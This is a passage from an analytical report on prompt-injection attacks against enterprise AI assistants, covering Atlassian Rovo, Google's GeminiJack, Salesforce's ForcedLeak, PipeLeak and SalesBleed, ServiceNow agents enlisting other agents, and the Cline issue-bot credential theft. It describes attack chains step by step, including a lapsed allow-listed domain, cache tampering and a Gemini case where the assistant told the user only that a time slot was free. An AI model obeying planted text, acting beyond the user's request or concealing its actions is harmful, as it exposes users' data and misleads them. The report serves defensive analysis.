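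The setting was a deterministic safeguard. If PromptArmor is right, it reliably disabled web search but left the other tool available, so an attacker didn't need to interfere with the setting. The report of the bypass rests on PromptArmor's testing alone, and the firm sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits from such findings. But the claim is specific, and Atlassian's later documentation is consistent with it. *Manage web access for Rovo* now describes two switches, both on by default, one for opening public web pages and one for searching the web. An administrator can't turn on the second without the first. In early August, The Hacker News described only a setting for web search, so Atlassian may have added the other switch after PromptArmor's report.

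Turning off web access should disable the tool that PromptArmor used, but Atlassian warns that it may not block a connected tool. PromptArmor also noticed that Rovo's answers display images from web addresses. Data left Copilot this way in EchoLeak, though PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack on Rovo using images. An administrator would need to test whether turning off web access affects these images, since the user's browser normally requests them.

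A company that wants to keep web access could require the user's approval only for addresses that the model composed. According to PromptArmor, Rovo had no protection against opening such addresses. The software would still open addresses that a search engine returned or the user typed without asking. Marta would then have to approve some harmless lookups, such as a catalogue address containing a part number the model had added. She would also need to see the full address, and might approve a long one without reading it.

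### Atlassian's response

Atlassian has fixed the attack that used a link, and links of this kind no longer make Rovo carry out the text inside them. A researcher under the name loacker described the attack on Bugcrowd, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. According to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid $6,000 for it in January, and deployed a fix on its own servers on 8 July 2026, 246 days after the report.

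PromptArmor reported the file-based attack on 23 May 2026 and received thanks and a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more, and published 74 days after its first report, stating that Rovo remained vulnerable. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix or establish whether the July repair had affected this attack. If PromptArmor's statement was accurate, Rovo could still send data to an address of an attacker's choosing four weeks after Atlassian had closed one way in.

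Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in further solutions. It pointed out that prompt injection affects AI systems across the industry. It also said that the attack requires a user with access to the customer's Atlassian system to give Rovo the untrusted content, and compared the attack to phishing. Atlassian advised customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source.

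That advice would help with an unexpected file or link. It helps much less with support tickets, which customers write and a company has to read. An employee may also be unable to see hidden text in a document, and a trustworthy colleague may have forwarded the document without seeing that text either.

### GeminiJack

In Google's Gemini Enterprise, an employee's search could trigger an attack, as the upload did in PromptArmor's example. Gemini Enterprise is a workplace assistant that can search Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other company data. The security company Noma Security found a flaw in it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma named the flaw GeminiJack and disclosed it publicly that December. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google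 service that companies use to build their own search systems.

The attacker planted text in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. If an employee's ordinary search later matched the planted item, Gemini read that item together with the company's own material. Gemini then searched for the data the attacker wanted and put the results in the address of an image. SC Media reports that the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

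The attack required an employee to ask the assistant something, as EchoLeak did, although SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes it as needing no user interaction. The attacker didn't need to know who would make the search, so the victim could be someone the attacker had never contacted. But the attacker couldn't control the timing, and the attack failed if no search retrieved the planted item.

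Google patched the flaw before Noma published it, but public descriptions of the change give little detail. The most specific is Rankiteo's *Noma Security*, a news aggregator's summary, which reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that retrieve and index content. This suggests that Google changed the product's structure rather than just adding another filter, which would be encouraging because Noma had called the flaw an architectural weakness. The summary doesn't establish whether outsiders' text and private files can still enter the same context.

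Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that effective detection requires inspecting everything that enters the assistant's context, including retrieved data and tool output. This would cover more than a filter on what the user types. But Microsoft's classifier also inspected incoming text, and EchoLeak got past it, so inspection is a poor substitute for limiting what the assistant can send.

Data can also leave without a website, through a calendar entry that an outsider can see. In January 2026, Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* described research by the security firm Miggo in which Gemini created a meeting and pasted the user's private data into it, while telling the user only that a time slot was free. Marta's tool for booking meetings would need the same scrutiny as her tool for sending mail.

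### What an administrator has to find out

Employees can put text where the assistant will find it, but so can some outsiders. Customers write support tickets, and suppliers may be able to edit shared folders. Atlassian's *Custom websites* lets companies add their own public sites to Rovo's search. If such a site publishes visitors' comments, those comments might enter the index too.

Connecting more sources to an assistant lets planted text expose more data. Suppose Marta's company has five data sources, and outsiders can write in two of them, the support tickets and a folder shared with suppliers. If a separate assistant searched each source, text planted in either of these two could expose only the source it was in. That makes two combinations of a source where text can be planted and a source it can expose. A single assistant that searches all five sources has 2 × 5 = 10 combinations.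 If the company then connects a chat system in which suppliers are guests, there are 3 × 6 = 18. In general, if outsiders can write in k of n sources, joining the sources raises the number of combinations from k to k × n. The administrator who approves the chat system probably considers whether its messages are sensitive, but may not consider that suppliers' messages can now expose the five older sources.

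An administrator's list of configured connectors may also be incomplete. Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly* distinguishes connectors that an administrator must enable from "Smart Link" connectors, which need no such setup and show results based on each user's permissions and history.

Several other Rovo settings cover less than their names suggest. A company can keep chosen SharePoint sites and shared Google drives out of Rovo's index. But Atlassian's *Manage blocklist and allowlist* explains that Rovo's chat can still fetch data from outside products when a user asks a question, using that user's own access. To prevent that, the administrator has to change permissions in SharePoint or Google Drive. These settings also can't exclude a single folder or anyone's personal Google drive.

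Blocking Rovo in one product is similar. If the administrator at Marta's company blocks it in Confluence to protect the pages there, Rovo's features disappear from Confluence. But according to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access*, AI that is active for any product on a site can use data from all the products there, so an employee who asks Rovo a question in Jira may still get an answer drawn from Confluence. Restricting Rovo to certain groups of employees would reduce the number of potential victims, but only Enterprise, the most expensive plan, allows this, according to the Atlassian feature request *Allow group-based Rovo access control on Standard and Premium plans*.

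Atlassian announced further controls in June 2026 as part of a paid security product. *Team US '26* (Nat, 2026), a post by one of the company's marketing managers, describes rules that stop confidential data from entering Rovo through connectors or chat, and more detailed logs of Rovo's actions. Nat acknowledges that the risk of confidential data slipping through grows with the number of connections. Such rules reduce what an attacker can steal, provided they detect the confidential material. The logs could help a company discover a leak that left no trace in the user's chat.

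### Why companies connect the sources anyway

Vendors argue that assistants should connect to everything because people don't know where the answer is. Atlassian promotes Rovo's search as a "unified place to access all your information" that respects existing permissions. *Rovo Search*, a guide that Syracuse University, a customer, wrote for its own staff, recommends it for finding knowledge without switching between systems. Web access also has practical uses. In a reply to Atlassian's announcement, one customer said he had set up an agent to look up other companies' technical documentation, which changed too often to copy into his own system.

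Varonis advises companies to disconnect integrations they don't use and to prevent Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and finance material. Companies lose almost nothing by removing an unused connector, and most employees never need to search personnel files. It is harder to decide what to do about sources that people use together, such as the tickets in which suppliers explain late deliveries and the confidential contracts that set the penalties. If the assistant could read only one of them, Marta would have to find the other and compare them herself.

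## Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow, where stored records reach agents with more authority

Many companies have a website form where potential customers enter a name, an employer and perhaps a few lines about what they want. Salesforce sells software that many companies use to keep customer records, and its Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission as a *lead*, a record of a possible customer. The lead goes into the company's customer relationship management (CRM) database, which also holds its contacts, accounts and deals.

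Salesforce also sells Agentforce, which companies use to build assistants that work on these records. An employee might ask one to go through last week's leads and draft a reply to each. The form therefore adds everyone on the web to W, the people who can write into the assistant's context, and a stranger doesn't need to know any employee's email address. Unlike an email, which arrives with an outside sender's name on it, a lead sits in the company's own database next to fields that employees filled in.

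### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, Noma Security, which also found GeminiJack, reported a way to steal data through this form and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. Its severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

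SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the demonstration, in which the researchers submitted a form containing instructions and Salesforce stored it as a lead. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process that lead, the assistant followed the instructions, collected email addresses from the CRM and sent them in a web request to an outside server.

An allow-list should have limited where such requests could go. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that the list included an old Salesforce domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could register it. The allow-list was a deterministic safeguard and compared names correctly, but its protection depended on Salesforce still owning the domain, which the code didn't check. SecurityWeek adds that the theft had a good chance of going unnoticed because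 the data would have gone to a trusted domain.

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for the product's users. Salesforce recovered the domain. On 8 September, 42 days after the report, it began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce from sending output to any address not on the list. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

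The new rule was mandatory. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed, or risk disrupting the service. A customer can now repeat Salesforce's mistake on its own list, for example by leaving a trade fair's website there after the fair is over. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid broad entries that admit sites where anyone can post, and to block images from a listed domain unless they need them.

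### Text that waits

BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* points out that the attack is hard to detect because planted text can stay inactive until an employee's routine work triggers it. An investigator who looks at the day of the leak will find an employee asking a normal question, while the form submission that caused it may be months older. Closing the form doesn't remove submissions already in the database, and Hackread relays advice to check existing leads for unusual ones.

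A stored record also gives an attacker more than one chance. Suppose that a planted lead misleads the assistant on only 2 percent of readings, and that employees' requests bring it into the context 40 times in a year (both figures are invented). If every reading were an independent trial, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Repeated readings of the same text by the same model are not really independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still well above 2 percent. The user can also change between readings. A junior salesperson's request might expose very little, but a month later the sales director, who has access to every account, might ask about the same lead.

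Text planted in an assistant's memory, as in CoSnitch, can also have a delayed effect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs that such text can take effect weeks later, in unrelated tasks. A company could switch off the memory and keep the assistant, but it can't realistically stop storing customer enquiries.

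### The same form again

In April 2026 Capsule Security showed that text submitted through a public lead form could still steer Agentforce, in an attack it called PipeLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) attributes the flaw to the agents treating form input as trusted instructions. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default before an agent acted by email.

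OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, classifies these findings as an incident with realised harm. An AI system wrote that classification. The entry names no victim and identifies only Capsule's researchers as having found the flaws, so it is poor evidence that criminals had exploited the flaws.

Another security research group, Zenity Labs, published a third attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. It also began with a Web-to-Lead form, according to Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. In *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, Antipov (2026) notes that the stranger's instruction again stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the assistant to process the record. The researchers took company names and deal sizes, and wrote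 that they could have asked for anything the agent's record-query tool could access. Their attack got past Trusted URLs, the safeguard that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak.

Attackers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets) in the workplace chat system Slack, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Employees have more reason to trust such a message when it comes from their company's own assistant. An allow-list of outside addresses does little to stop the message itself, since the company may want its assistant to post in Slack.

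Zenity reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce finished the fix on 18 August, seven to eleven weeks later. All three of Salesforce's fixes, like most of the fixes to Copilot, restricted what the assistant could send but still let it read text from strangers.

### Agents that enlist other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets a company deploy several assistants, or agents, each with its own instructions and tools. An agent that can't finish a task can pass part of it to another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a finding by its researcher Aaron Costello that text in a record could lead an agent with harmless tools to pass work to an agent with powerful ones.

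AppOmni lists three conditions for one agent to enlist another. The underlying model has to support discovery, both agents have to belong to the same team, and the agent that receives the work has to be marked as discoverable. All three held by default. Both models that a customer could choose as the default supported discovery. When an administrator published agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow's software put them in the same team and marked them as discoverable. Administrators often didn't realise that they had created a team.

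Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and sorted support tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of record. He also created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's.

1. The low-ranking user submitted a ticket containing instructions. This needed only the user's own permission to create tickets.
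2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket. The agent read it with the administrator's permissions.
3. The sorting agent had no tool for what the text asked, so the platform found the record-keeping agent and gave it the work. That agent also ran with the administrator's permissions.
4. The record-keeping agent opened a ticket that the low-ranking user was not allowed to see, and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.
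5. The user opened that ticket, as its owner may, and read the contents.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Every permission check returned the correct result, as with Hardy's confused deputy. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email data out. The attack that used a ticket needed no outside address, so a list of trusted domains would not have stopped it.

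In this test, both agents had the administrator's permissions and differed only in their tools, so TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is a little misleading when it describes the problem as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The person who wrote the ticket was the one with few permissions, and the software never checked those permissions after the ticket was saved.

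### Authority through three agents

Suppose Marta's company puts a form on its website for firms that want to become suppliers, and sets up three agents. The intake agent reads applications, the records agent looks up and changes supplier records, including prices, and the mail agent sends messages. The agents can ask one another for help, and each runs with the permissions of whoever started the task. A stranger applies on Monday, and on Thursday Marta asks for a summary of the new applications.

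| Step | Who wrote the text that prompts it | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| The form saves the application | The stranger | The form's, which allow it only to add an application |
| The intake agent opens the application | Marta | Marta's |
| The intake agent asks the records agent for a rival's prices | The stranger | Marta's |
| The records agent looks up the prices and asks the mail agent to send them to the applicant | The intake agent's model, passing on what the stranger wanted | Marta's |
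| The mail agent sends the message | The records agent's model | Marta's |

The stranger's authority ended when the form saved the application. Everything after that ran on Marta's, though she asked only for a summary.

By the last step, the mail agent's context may contain no sentences the stranger wrote. It contains a request from another of the company's agents to send some prices to a supplier, which is the kind of task the mail agent is built for. A filter that looks for hostile text would have its best chance of catching the attack when the intake agent reads the application. Its chances would fall at every hand-over, because each model restates the request in its own words.

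In the notation used earlier, let agent 1 have writers W₁ and effects E₁, and agent 2 have W₂ and E₂. If agent 1 can enlist agent 2, everyone in W₁ can influence agent 2's context, and the effects open to them grow from E₁ to E₁ ∪ E₂, everything either agent can do. An administrator who checks each agent separately will correctly find that the intake agent, which reads strangers' text, can't do any damage, and that the mail agent, which can, doesn't read strangers' text. The team is still unsafe because strangers can influence the mail agent through the intake agent.

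Giving each agent its own account would not necessarily help. The records agent's account would have to open every supplier's record, so it might have more access than Marta's. A stricter rule would let an enlisted agent do only what every agent before it in the chain was also allowed to do. This would stop the theft, because the intake agent isn't allowed to read prices. But agents enlist each other to do things they can't do themselves, so the rule would also block useful requests. Marta, for example, could no longer ask the intake agent whether an applicant is cheaper than her present supplier.

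AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs into separate teams and running powerful tools in *supervised mode*, where a user reviews each action before it runs. Marta would probably notice a message that sent one supplier's prices to another. But she might well approve the earlier lookup of those prices, since it looks like an ordinary part of assessing an application.

### A vendor's test of a newer model

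In all these cases, a model followed text that it should have treated as information, so a better model ought to help. Reco, a company that sells security for business software, tested Claude Fable 5 (since succeeded by Fable 5.2) on 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released it. *Inside Claude Fable 5* (Alfasi, 2026) describes simulated business agents, each with instructions, tools, memory and a conversation already under way. The testers put attacks into the user's message, a tool's output or the agent's memory.

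Fable 5 did well, with an average risk score of 0.044 across five categories, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.036 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.190. A simulated ServiceNow agent running on Fable 5 scored zero. But in a simulated Agentforce agent, the model followed a note that testers had planted in a lead record and searched for another company's deals, even though the agent's instructions said to treat the contents of record fields as data and never obey them.

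This one success shows that such a failure was possible, and the low score suggests it was uncommon in this test. The model ran a search the user hadn't asked for, but the data was made up and Alfasi doesn't describe the results reaching an outsider, so the test doesn't show a complete theft.

The test design has several weaknesses. Alfasi describes 10 agents × 99 scenarios × 3 places to plant text, which would make 2,970 combinations, but reports 431 evaluations without explaining how the team chose them. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 3, so the risk score is not an attack success rate. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time, which can count as perfectly safe even though an employee would then have to do the work some other way. The published method puts the model into one agent at a time, so the ServiceNow agent's score of zero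 is weak evidence about the safety of agents that enlist others.

### Model, defaults or configuration

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI", but he considered that alarming because the behaviour followed from default options. AppOmni had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, since on 19 November it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks (AppOmni, 2025).

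Costello's attack can be blamed on the model, since one that never followed instructions in a ticket would have made the attack fail under any settings. Noma's report, reposted by Nytro (2025) in *ForcedLeak*, likewise points to the model's failure to tell data from instructions. But no vendor can currently promise a model that never follows instructions in a ticket, and Reco's test found a lapse even in one of the most resistant models. In Pogorelec (2026), *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Amazon's cloud division and the training organisation SANS conclude that instructions in a prompt are only suggestions, and that the dependable control is to deny by default anything an agent hasn't been permitted to do.

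ServiceNow's technology chief, Pat Casey, reached a similar view of an internal test in 2025. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that the company's staff talked an agent for routine personnel requests into changing employees' salaries, and describes this as a gap in permissions, not a failure of the model. That seems right, because a system that enforced read-only access to salaries would have refused the change however persuasive the staff were. By the same reasoning, though, ServiceNow can't blame the model for the Now Assist finding and has to defend the permissions and settings it shipped.

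Vendors can fairly reply that customers know their own business. The AI Agent Index, an MIT survey of agent products, notes that ServiceNow's customers define who can invoke an agent and what data it can reach. Salesforce writes that every company using agents must ensure that "no AI model has unchecked authority". Besides the three defaults, Costello's attack relied on a ticket-reading agent and a record-changing agent that he had put on the same channel. The tools also had to run without supervision, which is an option for each tool.

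Still, customers can only take responsibility for settings they know about. Now Assist formed the team in the background, so an administrator would have had to discover this before deciding against it. ServiceNow knew how the feature worked and could have made new agents undiscoverable by default. Some customers would have found the product less impressive at first, but they could have turned discovery on for the agents that needed it. Most of the responsibility for the default therefore lies with ServiceNow, and better documentation only partly fulfils it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list newer default models and optional email alerts for unusual agent behaviour. These may make an attack less likely to succeed or easier to notice, but they do not change whose permissions an enlisted agent uses.

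Responsibility is easier to assign in ForcedLeak, because the lapsed domain was Salesforce's own and customers had no reason to check who owned it. Salesforce was also responsible for fixing the bypass of Trusted URLs in SalesBleed. A customer that adds a careless entry to its own list is responsible for that entry. A ServiceNow customer is likewise responsible if it turns on a setting that is off by default and that AppOmni warns about. The setting makes an agent run all its tools without supervision if even one of them is allowed to run that way.

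## Cline's issue-sorting bot, which acted with no user watching

Text planted in Copilot or Agentforce does nothing until an employee asks a question or clicks a link. Other assistants start automatically when an event occurs, such as a complaint arriving. With this *event-triggered automation*, the person who causes the event decides both when the model runs and what it reads. Marta might notice a strange answer to her question, but when an event starts the assistant, there may be nobody waiting for one.

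Cline is an AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. Its developers work on its code in public on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, a public post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025, the developers added a bot to sort these issues. GitHub's automation service started the bot each time somebody opened an issue. The bot used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and had tools for reading and changing files, searching the web and running commands on a temporary machine.

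Anthropic's software for connecting Claude to GitHub can limit who starts it, but Cline had set it to accept everyone. In the *Post-mortem* that Cline published after the incident, the company concedes that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". (A shell is a program that runs typed commands.)

Many projects run similar automation. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, counted about 30,300 files on GitHub that set up automated jobs, or *workflows*, with the same Anthropic software. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed 496 cases that an outsider could exploit, 429 of them through the text of an issue. Of the 1,033 ready-made components for such workflows that they also examined, only 21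 had an explicit setting for who may start them.

### From an issue to a release

The bot's official permissions let it read the project's code and write on issues, but not change the code or publish anything. A reviewer who checked only those permissions would probably have approved the bot.

The danger came from a *build cache*, which stores files that workflows use repeatedly so that they don't have to be downloaded for every run. GitHub let all the workflows on the main version of Cline's code share one cache, even those that never used it. Another workflow built and published a test version of Cline every night. It loaded software components from the cache and had the credentials for publishing to npm, a registry developers install packages from, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

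The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out in late December how a stranger could get from one workflow to the other, and later published the details as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. In general terms, the chain has five links:

1. A stranger opens an issue with instructions in its title.
2. GitHub starts the bot, the software copies the title into the context, and the model runs a command that the title asks for. The stranger's program is now running on the bot's machine.
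3. That program replaces files in the shared cache.
4. The nightly workflow loads the altered files and runs them, with the publishing credentials in reach.
5. The altered files send the credentials to the stranger, who can then publish software as Cline.

The nightly credentials could also publish the production releases that most people install. The marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but that rule covered Cline's own release process, which someone with the nightly credentials could bypass.

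In the notation used earlier, the bot had everyone on GitHub in W and little in E. The nightly workflow had a large E, no strangers in W, and no language model. The cache let strangers influence both, so the effects open to them grew to E₁ ∪ E₂, as when one ServiceNow agent enlisted another. But here no agent sent a request to anything. The connection was a folder of files set up to save time, so even a careful list of which agents can call which others would not have included it.

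### What the model contributed

Only the second link depended on a language model. A conventional script that sorted issues by keyword would have treated any instructions in the title as plain text. Khan reports that Claude carried out the planted instruction every time he tried it on a copy of Cline's repository, but he does not say how many times he tried.

A newer model might have refused. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories, and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) resisted all four similar attacks placed in an issue or in the description of a proposed code change. But they ran each attack only five times, and calculated that no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent. An attacker can also try again by opening another issue.

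The other links in the attack relied on weaknesses that predate such bots. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the incident to one in December 2024, when attackers got in with code and misused GitHub automation to publish malicious packages of the Ultralytics software. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the account behind the attack on Cline had targeted a test repository at the company New Relic a day earlier. There it used a conventional programming mistake, a workflow that pasted text from outsiders into a command.

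The mistake at New Relic can be reliably fixed, as SQL injection can, by keeping the outsider's text separate from the command. Snyk similarly advises developers of bots like Cline's never to paste an issue title straight into the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the model only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted tool. The text would then arrive as a tool result, which developers train models to trust less. This probably helps, but the model still has to read the issue to sort it.

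### The unanswered report

Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately 39 days before he made it public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer, then to the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with instructions for the bot in its title |
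| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly workflow fails several times in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Someone anonymous tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
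| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes cline@2.3.0 on npm with one of those credentials |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks the release as one not to use, having published a clean version |

Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. The delay looks worse because removing the bot took only half an hour once someone decided to do it.

During the clean-up on 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. The developers checked a management page that listed no active credentials, but it didn't show the exposed one. The anonymous message the next day gave Cline a second chance to find the error, but Cline replied that it had completed a full rotation. After the unauthorised release, it acknowledged that it should have investigated Khan's warning more carefully.

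Khan's publishing details of the unrepaired weakness on 9 February probably did not lead to the release on 17 February, because Bargury's timeline puts the hostile issue 12 days before Khan published. Khan's testing may have helped the attacker, though. He had tried the attack on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker probably found it there. In a later note, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan said he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

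### Is the route of the theft established?

Nobody disputes that someone used a stolen npm credential to publish the release, but sources differ on whether the thief got it through the bot. The Hacker News (2026) describes Khan's chain and states that this is exactly what happened. Snyk also treats it as fact, and Bargury reaches the same conclusion with "high confidence". The AI Incident Database writes that the attacker "reportedly" used this route. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is more cautious still and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft.

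The circumstantial evidence is strong. Bargury recovered the title of the hostile issue from a public archive of GitHub activity after the issue had disappeared, and it closely followed Khan's test. Three days later, the nightly workflow began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of a cache-tampering tool he had written and released publicly. The anonymous message about working credentials came next, and the release followed a week after that.

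No published record shows the credential leaving the nightly workflow. The public archive records the issues people opened, but not what programs then did on GitHub's machines. Khan wrote on 9 February that it was unclear whether the person who tampered with the cache had come in through the bot, though he thought that was the most obvious path. The thief very probably did get in through the bot. If so, they got in before Cline removed it on 9 February, and then kept the credential for at least eight days.

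The thief's identity and motive remain unknown. Bargury thinks the account belongs to someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, thinks the release looked more like a prank than a serious attack. Both guesses fit the release, which did surprisingly little given that the thief could have run any program on thousands of machines.

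### What the release did

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, popular and legitimate, that runs on a person's own computer and can use its files and run commands. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that no breach is more serious than this kind. The rating is reasonable for what this package did to the people who installed it, but it takes little account of what the thief could have published with the same credential.

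Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a news item that takes its title from the blog post it links to, counts these downloads as machines. The two numbers are not the same, because one company's build system may download a package many times, and security firms download new packages to inspect them. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's npm package over 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The bad release thus seems to have received roughly normal traffic for that length of time, including the usual automatic downloads. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the release did reach some real computers.

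Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install because it runs permanently in the background and could give an attacker lasting access. But Plate reports that the release neither installed nor started that background service, and an LWN reader adds that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model. Most of those affected therefore probably ended up with an unwanted program that never ran.

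Cline states that no user data was accessed. The company can't see what happened on its users' computers, so this is an inference from the contents of the package. It is a good one, because Cline compared every file with the previous version and SafeDep also found no code for stealing data. Cline also checked every release on its four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised release.

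### Which change would have broken the chain?

Removing the bot's command tool would have stopped the attack at its second step. Khan recommends limiting such a bot to reading files and making the few GitHub requests needed for sorting. Isbarov and colleagues tested a similar restriction on AI reviewers of proposed code changes. With no defences, the reviewers completed all five ordinary tasks, and all nine attacks succeeded. With restricted tools, they completed four tasks, because the fifth needed a shell, and five attacks succeeded. Four of those attacks misled the reviewers into approving bad code, and the other ran up the owner's bill for using the model.

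A bot needs a shell less for sorting issues than for reviewing code. Without one, Cline's bot might not have been able to try to reproduce reported faults, but it could still have applied labels and pointed out duplicates. A stranger could then have gotten an issue mislabelled, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. The restriction also has to cover how the model's answer is used. In 419 of the 496 exploitable cases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, a later script used text from the model, so an attacker could cause harm even if the model had no tools.

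Cline could have broken the third link by using separate caches, or by not using a cache in any workflow that held publishing credentials. Khan estimates that going without the cache would add a few minutes to each build. Strangers could still have run commands on the bot's machine, but the only secret directly within reach there was the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. That would have been expensive for Cline but would not have endangered its users. Cline's plugin for the JetBrains editors already had this kind of protection. It was in another repository with its own credentials, so the attack could not reach it.

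Short-lived credentials would have stopped the release of 17 February. With this method, npm accepts a credential that GitHub issues for one run of a workflow and that expires soon afterwards, so a thief can't use it a week later. The method might not stop someone who had already tampered with the workflow and acted during the run. It mostly takes work to set up, and Cline had done that work by 17 February. Plate found that a nightly version from that day used the new method, but that Cline had not turned off the old kind of credential.

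If a maintainer had needed to approve each run, someone would have seen the hostile title before the model processed it. They might not have stopped the run, especially as attackers can put instructions in parts of an issue that GitHub does not display. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports real examples of this. Isbarov and colleagues point out that approving a run does not make it any less exposed. The drawback of approval is also greatest here, because a maintainer who reads every new issue has already done much of the sorting. Accepting only issues from trusted accounts has a similar drawback, since a public issue tracker exists largely so that strangers can submit issues.

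Removing the command tool was therefore the best single change, and separating the caches was nearly as easy. Neither required a more resistant model or a way to recognise hostile text. Projects that run such bots would benefit from both, because removing the tool protects against strangers who mislead the model, and separating the caches protects against any other way of getting code into a minor workflow.

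Cline's repairs went further than any one of these. It removed the bot, and any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and npm now accepts its releases only with short-lived credentials. When Cline revokes a credential, its staff must now test the credential itself instead of relying on a management page. The company also hired outside firms to audit its systems and began setting deadlines for answering security reports. Such a deadline could have prevented the incident, since Cline had 27 days after Khan's first report to remove the bot before the hostile issue appeared.

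## The LLMail-Inject contest on a simulated email assistant

Reports of flaws like those in Copilot, Rovo and Agentforce leave out most failed attempts. Microsoft collected both failed and successful attempts through LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to misdirect a simulated email assistant.

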